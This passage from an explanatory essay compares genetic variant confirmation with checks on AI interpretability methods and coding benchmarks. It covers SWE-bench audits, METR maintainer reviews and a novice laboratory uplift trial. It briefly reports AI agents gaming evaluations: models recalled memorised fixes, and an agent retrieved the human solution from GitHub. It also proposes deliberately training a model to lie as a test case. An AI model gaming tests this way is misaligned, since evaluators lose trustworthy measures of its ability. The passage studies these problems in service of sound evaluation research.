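The comparison is a little unfair to the score, because an estimate can be wrong by more than 50% and still be too small to matter. When the team sorted components by the size of their true effect, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in all but the smallest quarter. (Its AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was above 0.97.)

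### What the correction recovers

The correction works much better on some tasks than on others. The next table shows the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is the one about John and Mary, and the facts task is to predict the next word of a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
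|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On the facts task, the errors were still close to half the range after five steps. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

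Correcting only the flagged components can save a lot of computing. On the names task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But the choice of threshold matters. At 0.3, the procedure flagged 7 to 19% of the components in three other models and reduced the median error by only 10 to 30%.

The attention head L4H11 in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, shows why the method could be useful. Activation patching measured its effect on the names task at 0.77, seventh of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17, which placed the head 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

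The flag recovered L4H11 because attribution patching produces an estimate for every component, including those that look unimportant. In genetics, confirmation criteria apply only to calls the software has made. A laboratory has no list of near misses unless it deliberately keeps its filters loose.

But the last step of Screen–Flag–Fix replaces a rough calculation with a better one of the same type, so it is not confirmation in the Sanger sense. It is more like Counsyl's manual review of the same reads. Running activation patching on L4H11 would have given the exact effect, 0.77, with one forward pass per pair of prompts. A researcher could use the reliability score to choose components and activation patching to test them.

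### Learning from a few exact measurements

A Sanger test checks one variant in one patient. In interpretability, an exact measurement can also help correct estimates that nobody has checked. Guided-AP, the method Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) propose in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, relies on many components' estimates being wrong in the same direction on a single prompt.

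The method first runs activation patching on a small pilot sample of components, chosen to include both large and small estimates. It then adds the median error in that sample to every unchecked estimate. For example, if the pilot estimates are typically 0.02 too low, it raises every unchecked estimate by 0.02. It uses the rest of the budget for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates.

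The team tried this on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements per layer, which covers under 2% of a layer's 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to test the largest estimates. The reduction was 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

These gains depend on a representative pilot. When the team instead calculated the shift from tested components that had been chosen for their large estimates, the error went up in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. Components at the top of the ranking have different errors from the rest, so checking them reveals little about the others' errors.

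The benefit also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little if those are all the researcher needs. It is more useful for accurately estimating a whole layer. Guided-AP took about two seconds per layer to bring the average error on the Gemma names task below 1%, compared with 16 seconds for testing the largest estimates. Testing was quicker on a grammar task, and Guided-AP did not reach 1% on the facts task.

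A second version of Guided-AP uses exact measurements from earlier prompts. If attribution patching tends to make a similar error each time it estimates a particular attention head's effect, a researcher can find the average error from a few exact measurements, then correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new prompts without testing them. On the facts task, this reduced the error by 75 to 79% compared with uncorrected attribution patching in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. That baseline is much easier to beat than the one used for the 17 to 26% figure.

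The learned correction can also increase error, as it did by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they took their measurements where the estimates were large. Where the method did help, they project that it would take between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computing as its setup used, so exact tests are a better use of computing for analyses with fewer prompts.

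Genetics has no close equivalent to this kind of correction. HudsonAlpha's software selected which calls to re-test but did not change any. A variant is either present or absent, so a laboratory cannot improve an unchecked call by adding the average error of its neighbours.

### How close the parallel is

Activation patching clearly meets the requirement that the check be slower than the screen, but the difference matters only when there are many components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them all on 50 pairs of prompts takes about 51,000 patched runs. Zhang and Wang needed such exhaustive measurements to calculate the errors in their tables. Researchers can therefore often check every attention head. The screen is more important for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, though features may be easier to test than their number suggests, because only a few are active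 at any position and the inactive ones usually have no effect to measure.

The two methods also measure the same thing, arguably in a stricter sense than NGS and Sanger do. Attribution patching is a mathematical approximation of activation patching, so both give results for the same component in the same units, and those results can be compared directly.

Activation patching is also more accurate than Sanger sequencing, whose first result is wrong about once in 300 tests. A patched run has no primers that can fail, and repeating it gives the same result apart from rounding. Rounding can matter when effects are very small. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated their Gemma results at higher precision, the advantage of Guided-AP shrank from 17–26% to 10–23%. Rounding aside, if the two patching methods disagree, the error is in attribution patching. This is partly true by definition, because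 the effect that both methods are meant to measure is defined as the result of activation patching. Some researchers doubt that this effect is the right thing to measure.

The parallel is weakest on independence. Activation patching does not use the straight-line approximation, so it catches errors that come from it. But the two methods otherwise share the same model, pair of prompts and measure of the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that these choices can change the result. In GPT-2 XL, whether a group of middle layers stood out as important for recalling facts depended on how the researchers corrupted the prompt and how many layers they patched together. Attribution scores also vary strongly from one input to another, according to work cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). If the prompts are badly chosen, both methods may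 reach the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose a neuron responds to European places in general. Replacing its Barcelona activation with its Beijing activation would make "Spain" less likely, so attribution patching could give it a high score and activation patching would confirm the effect. A researcher might then label it a neuron for Spanish cities. Neither method would reveal the mistake, because Barcelona and Beijing differ in continent as well as country. Activation patching can correct errors in the analysis but not a problem already in the data, so in this respect it is more like running a better variant caller on the same reads than like Sanger sequencing.

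Comparing Barcelona with Paris instead would show that the neuron's activation hardly changes between two European cities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks of this type, including trying new families of prompts, removing the component and patching unrelated parts of the model as a control. These checks are closer to designing new primers, as the Florence laboratory did for its *LTBP2* patient.

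## The case that interpretability lacks a reference method

When the Florence laboratory designed new primers, it was trying to establish whether the patient had a T on one copy of *LTBP2*, on both or on neither. That fact did not depend on anyone sequencing the gene. There may be no such fact behind the claim that a feature in a language model "represents deception". Activation patching can measure what happens when the feature changes, but someone chose the word "deception" to sum up many such effects, and another person could choose a different word without misreading any data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" as an open problem.

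### Sharing out the credit

The same difficulty arises with input attributions, which divide a model's output among the parts of its input. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image, for example by how steeply the output changes with that pixel. An input's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

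Attribution methods that measure each input's contribution by adding inputs one at a time must fill in values for the inputs still missing. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two measurements that are always equal, and its formula uses only the second. If the missing measurements are filled in with values from random other patients, the first measurement gets no credit because the formula ignores it. If the software instead infers the missing measurement from the known one, knowing the first reveals the second, and each gets half the credit. Both calculations are correct, and no further test of the model could determine which one gives the first measurement's true importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such results, asks researchers to disclose this ambiguity when their inputs are correlated.

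### Negative controls for saliency maps

Because nobody could say what a correct saliency map looked like, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to identify maps that had to be wrong. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. The second trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

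Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers the team randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using a late layer. Looking at the maps was a poor way to tell good methods from bad. With integrated gradients, a popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals.

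Failing the test is strong evidence against using a method to explain what a model has learned, but passing is much weaker evidence in the method's favor. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did. The closest equivalent in genetics is a negative control, a tube of water that goes through the whole sequencing process. Finding variants in the water indicates contamination, but finding none doesn't confirm any patient's variant.

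Even the failures depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed the first test. The 2026 checklist still calls for researchers to report at least one of the two tests, along with a measure of faithfulness, which is how well the attribution reflects what the model uses.

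The deletion test, a common measure, removes pixels in order of their claimed importance and records how quickly the model's score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the pixels back. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two into a single score, though it acknowledges that the results can depend on the settings.

An important setting in the deletion test is what replaces a deleted pixel. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even in linear models. For example, if a model's output is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, setting *b* to zero changes the output by 10 and setting *a* to zero changes it by only 3, so *b* looks more important. If the test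 instead adds the same small amount of noise to each input, the noise in *a* changes the output three times as much, so *a* looks more important. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but this was because 80% of its score came while the images were still unlike anything the model had seen in training.

### What co-occurrence leaves open

Researchers often find sparse-autoencoder features by looking for ones that are active when a behaviour occurs. They then use the features to change the behaviour, either by steering (adding the feature's direction to the activations) or by ablation (setting the feature to zero). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether a feature's activity during a behaviour is evidence that the feature can be used to change that behaviour.

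In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The team picked this example after seeing the main results, but there is a general reason to expect such cases.

Suppose that features A and B are always either both on or both off, and compare two models.

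| | Both on | Both off | A switched off, B left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose output follows A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model whose output follows B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary prompts supply only the first two columns, where the models are identical. Any score calculated from those columns, such as a correlation, a difference between averages or the coefficient of a fitted predictor, must therefore be the same for both models, and more ordinary prompts would not change that. Switching off A distinguishes the models because it changes the output of only one.

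Real features are rarely tied together so perfectly, but the argument needs only some direction in which the observed activations never vary. Let F(*x*) be the model's output for activation *x*, let *x*₀ be one of the observed activations, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Now define a second response:

F′(*x*) = F(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*₀).

The extra term is zero at every observed activation, so the data cannot distinguish F′ from F. If an intervention moves the activations by *u* on average, its average effect under F′ differs from its average effect under F by *u* · ζ. If any part of *u* lies outside the directions that the data cover, this difference can be any number, because ζ can have any length. The same observations are then compatible with a large positive effect, a large negative one or none. In Guo's experiment, each group had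 at most eleven prompts, whose activations could differ in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

The team compared two kinds of prediction by ablating single features in four models. Gradient predictions, which use the same calculation as attribution patching, had the right sign in 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a probe, a linear model fitted to each feature's activity, had the right sign in 17 to 35%. The probe's rates were below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, and many of the features are active only at earlier ones. When the team steered a feature to five times its highest observed activation, most of the gradient estimates were off by more than half.

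These results count against treating co-occurrence as evidence of what an intervention will do. They do not count against interventions themselves, since a researcher with access to the model can run the experiment in the table's third column. Geneticists face the same problem when two variants are always inherited together. Family records cannot show which one causes a disease, but an experiment that alters one variant at a time might.

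Agreement between attribution methods also does little to confirm their results. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied Shapley values and two gradient-based methods to features of GPT-2 Small. The methods' importance rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects of steering. Some of that gap may come from the study's design, because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the steering experiment measured the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

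### Interventions need assumptions too

Running the intervention settles what it does, but a claim about the model's mechanism goes further. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that such claims depend on assumptions that researchers seldom state. They list three for activation patching:

- The patched components include every route by which the information affects the output.
- Patching does not open a route that the model normally leaves unused.
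- The output measure captures the property that the claim is about.

A circuit can do well on the standard tests even if one of these assumptions is false. As Lin and Liu put it, "Validation is not identification." A validation score measures what changed after an intervention, while identification is the argument that this change points to one mechanism rather than another. They want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Sanger sequencing, for example, depends on PCR copying both alleles. The Florence laboratory knew this, so it knew what to check when the first trace disagreed with NGS.

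Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and only two clearly separated validation from causal support. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not be expected to contain one. The case for stating assumptions does not depend on either count.

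*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how the second assumption can fail. It studied a version of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation lying along one direction. For example, a component's activation might consist of two numbers, (1, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. The first number has no effect on later layers. The second would affect them, but it is 0 on both prompts, so the component plays no part in how the model tells A from B. Patching the whole activation from A into B changes only the first number and leaves the output as it was.

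Now patch only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. With *a* and *b* for the two activations, the patched activation is

*b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *v*) *v* = (½, ½).

Changing the second number from 0 to ½ affects later layers and may move the output towards the answer for prompt A. The patch took the difference between the prompts from a number that nothing in the model uses and wrote it into one that the model does not use for this purpose. The result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model stores that difference along *v*.

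Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in language models, both on the names task about John and Mary and in factual recall. On the names task, the misleading direction was in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the model's answer. They do not reject the method. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that carried the same information, and its role held up in further experiments.

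### Many circuits, one behaviour

Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways that fitted the activations. Wider networks had even more explanations, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number.

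Something similar happens in a real language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit chose the right name in every test sentence. After 20 searches, the circuits included 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 of these appeared in every circuit, yet the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%. Attribution patching was also unstable, since changing only the names in the sentences changed which connections it selected.

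If two Sanger tests of the same DNA gave different bases, a laboratory would know that at least one was wrong. By contrast, two different circuits can both pass the same interpretability test, so passing is no reason to call either one *the* circuit for the task.

Like the deletion test, this test has an adjustable setting, because researchers who keep only one circuit must choose what the rest of the model outputs. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), one choice made the named circuit look no better than a random set of attention heads. The circuit did much better when the replacement values came from comparable prompts. Keeping only the circuit then reduced the model's margin on one task by 0.28, compared with 0.65 for random heads.

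### Narrower claims

Defenders can answer that many of these disputes come from claiming too much. There are many candidates for "the circuit for the names task", but the narrower claim that a circuit is sufficient when everything else is zero is true of both circuits that Chen's team compared.

The effect of removing something from the intact model is just as definite. Chen and colleagues found three connections that were enough on their own for the model to get 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. The team emphasises that no single connection is indispensable, and when it split the task into its two sentence patterns, it also found circuits that used none of the three. But anyone can repeat the removals and should get the same numbers.

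Although the first two circuits overlap by only 4.1%, removing one from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, which is roughly chance. More than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit can do the task alone when everything else is silenced, but it does not take over when the first is removed.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help someone control it. They report that researchers defended their method this way after Makelov's team criticised it. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for steering, even if the model doesn't normally use it. This reply is less reassuring to a developer who wants to remove one circuit to stop a model from deceiving people, because another circuit might cause the same deception.

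### Models with known answers

Genetics laboratories measure their errors on samples with known variants, such as those from Genome in a Bottle, and interpretability researchers can build something similar. The compiler Tracr, for example, turns a short program into transformer weights, so its user knows what each part of the model is for. Benchmarks based on such models score a method by how closely the circuit it finds matches the one built into the model. Chen and colleagues object that this scoring assumes a single right answer and would penalise a method for finding another circuit that works equally well.

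A weaker kind of reference sample has a known cause in its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by either deleting a sentence's only emotional word or adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether attribution scores could identify the features whose activity had changed.

| Edit | Changed feature outranks an unchanged one | Model's preference moves as expected |
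|---|---|---|
| Clause added | 79% | 70% |
| Word deleted | 52% | 77% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column, so the methods did fairly well on additions and failed on deletions. That failure would not have shown up in a benchmark made only of additions. The reference was not fully reliable either. In about a quarter of the pairs, the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved the wrong way or not at all, as the last column shows. The researchers also knew only which words had changed, not which features the model relied on.

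It is unclear how well methods that succeed on planted examples work on ordinary models. A Genome in a Bottle sample contains the same kind of DNA as a patient's sample, and laboratories still rely on the results only in its reliable regions. A compiled model probably differs more from a trained one than two people's genomes differ from each other. Its parts have clearly separated functions, so a method could recover 95% of its circuit and do far worse on a model that learned from text. Planting a behaviour instead of a mechanism avoids some of this artificiality, but knowing the behaviour may not reveal the mechanism. The XOR networks' task was completely known, and thousands of mechanisms were still possible.

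Planted examples are therefore better at exposing bad methods than at certifying good ones, but they can still make a vague label testable. A developer could train a copy of a model to lie about one subject and answer truthfully about everything else. A feature labelled "deception" should then be active when the copy lies and inactive when it makes an honest mistake. If it weren't, the label would be doubtful. A feature that passed would be correctly labelled for this kind of lying, though a model that learned to deceive without being deliberately trained to might do it differently.

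### Checking against the cell

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) ranks evidence for interpretation methods in five tiers. Tests with known answers are in the fourth tier. The fifth and highest tier is for findings that lead to new predictions about the world, which experiments then confirm. Models of biology are well suited to producing such evidence because the genes they describe can be studied in the laboratory.

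Some researchers take strong attention between two genes in models such as Geneformer, which was trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, as a sign that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared this reading with CRISPR experiments, which silence one gene and record which others change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, attention scored 0.70 at picking out the affected genes, the same as a simple correlation between the genes' activity. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.88, even though that ranking ignores which gene was silenced. Adding attention to simple measures like this did not improve the predictions.

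Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched known gene regulation. The attention score fell from 0.704 to 0.701, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop.

This is strong evidence against using attention as a map of gene regulation. It is weaker evidence about Geneformer's mechanism, because the model may never have learned which genes regulate which, or may have stored that information outside its attention. CRISPR data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If the model has learned something wrong about the cell, a correct interpretation of the model can also give a false account of the cell.

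Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found a case where this distinction may matter. They applied five attribution methods to three models that predict where proteins bind to DNA, then compared the highlighted bases with known binding sites. In the model they report in detail, all five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, but almost never found the site for SP1. SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, so a model could predict binding well from the overall composition of the sequence without locating the site. An attribution faithful to such a model would miss the site too.

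Such comparisons are rare even where they are possible. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods in genomics, and only 2.81% had tested their interpretations with laboratory experiments. Nearly half relied on someone judging by eye whether the result seemed right. Expert judgement can be more rigorous. In a study of inherited heart disease that Sanchez and Yu describe, biologists reviewed a list of gene interactions found by an algorithm, with random interactions included as controls, and did not know which ones the algorithm had ranked highly.

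## Whether the slower test measures the same thing as the benchmark

When NGS and Sanger give different bases for the same position in a patient's DNA, at least one of them is wrong, because both methods measure the same thing. A benchmark and a slower test of an AI model can give different results and both be right. A model might pass the tests on 80% of programming tasks while the people who maintain the software turn down half of its work. The tests only check whether the code behaves correctly, while the maintainers also care whether they can read it and whether it fits the rest of the project.

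Some slow tests check whether the score is correct, meaning that the model solved the tasks it got credit for and failed the others. Others check what people infer from the score, such as that the model could do a programmer's job. Genetics makes a similar distinction between analytical and clinical validity. If the first kind of test disagrees with the benchmark, the benchmark may be wrong, but if the second kind disagrees, the score may be accurate and only the inference mistaken.

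### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests used to grade it. The patch must pass both the tests that the old code fails because of the problem and the tests that check whether the patch broke anything else.

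OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping the 500 that looked sound. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every flaw they reported.

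They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In about 26 more, the tests covered features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but they could account for most of the remaining failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so if it failed all 82 faulty ones, about 86% of its recorded failures would be due to errors in the benchmark. Beck's team found the same pattern with Sanger refutations.

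The real share is probably lower, because models have passed problems they should not have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

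Faulty tests therefore lowered the scores and memorization raised them, and the audit does not give the net effect. The two errors also need different checks. An engineer can catch a faulty test by reading a rejected patch and seeing that it works. Reading may not reveal that a model recalled a patch from its training data, because the recalled patch may be flawless. Such a patch is correctly counted as a pass, but the resulting score is not evidence of how the model would do on problems whose solutions it has never seen.

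OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in the year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

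That is hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The gap is partly explained by broken tests that are too lenient and let incomplete patches through. In 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69, this was the fault the engineers gave most often. But by their count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if it passed all 69 lenient ones, at least 36 of the others it passed had a different fault, such as a test that demands an unstated detail. (By the agents' count, at least 26 did.) The model may have guessed or remembered the details, or the reviewers may have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could work out.

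Scores also depend on how the evaluators run the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models work on SWE-bench Verified, the test environments, and the limit on how much text a model could use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models performed significantly better when Epoch AI re-evaluated them. Two organisations can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a marking error.

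### New questions of the same kind

The most direct way to detect memorised answers is to write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new set, GSM1k, than on the original, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

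This kind of test comes closer to Sanger confirmation than an audit does. It measures the same ability, gives a result in the same units and should not share the main error, since a model cannot have memorised questions written after its training. However, the new questions must be as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, a lower score could be mistaken for a sign of memorisation, so people who have seen neither set should try both to compare their difficulty.

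Programming has a looser equivalent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 problems from outside its usual test suite, drawn from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). It had succeeded about half the time on METR's older tasks that would take a person about an hour. The new problems had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so the two results agree about as well as anyone could expect from so small a sample.

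A model may be able to look up answers even to new questions. In several attempts, the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR discarded those attempts, inspected all the other runs on the same problems, and found a few more. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have counted these attempts as successes.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

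METR next asked whether the projects could merge the patches, meaning accept them into their code, without substantial further work. Its staff reviewed 15 patches by hand, one per problem, and judged that none was ready.

Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so this result does not fully refute the 38%. By the zero-error formula from the genetics white paper, no acceptable patches out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. METR found that all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. Only one had a fault in its core function, which the projects' tests should have caught, so the review contradicted the tests on core function only once. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable.

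METR (2026) followed this up with four maintainers, who decide what gets merged into three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

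The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their verdicts are far noisier than Sanger results. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34 out of 100 patches, the adjusted rate is 34 / 0.68 = 50%, which implies that 50 of the patches were good enough and that the maintainers turned down 16 of those. About a quarter of the 66 rejections would then be mistakes.

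The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. It also treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted figure in the example between 43% and 63%. "Mistake" may also be the wrong word for these rejections, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. Many of the rejections probably reflected taste or standards that had changed since the original merge. Unlike whether a patient has a variant, whether a project should merge a patch depends partly on who is deciding.

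After the adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Noise in their decisions is too small to explain the gap, which appeared in all three projects.

Maintainers rejected patches for different reasons depending on the model. Claude Opus 4 had few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, so a test score alone would have overstated its progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and a test score would have shown little of that improvement. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

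METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for late-2026 models.

Benchmark designers can also make the fast test more like the slow one. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing its tasks, and each task comes with a maintainer's list of criteria for deciding whether to merge a patch. With a benchmark like this, a new panel of maintainers could review a sample of a model's patches and judge them on what the benchmark also measures, whether they should be merged. The panel's disagreement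 would then be evidence against the model's score.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the slower test is much further from the benchmark. Developers worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, and they have relied heavily on written questions for evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered such questions with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

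The laboratory study was a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 was added in August 2025, towards the end of the trial. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three of the five tasks.

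The first two rows of the table come from the written questions and the last two from the laboratory.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on written biology questions | about 5% | over 17% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, average score | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the bottom row, five of 76 people finished without AI and four of 77 finished with it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it about two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reading this row as proof that AI was no help would be a mistake, like reporting a failed Sanger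 run as a negative result.

The rest of the data is more informative. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each one. Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The factor on the written questions was about 3.4, which is above the whole interval, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference between the two factors. However, the team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

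Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the study of written questions, AI helped novices a great deal, so inexperience cannot explain the whole gap, which leaves more of it to be explained by the practical work. This comparison is loose because the two studies had different participants and tasks.

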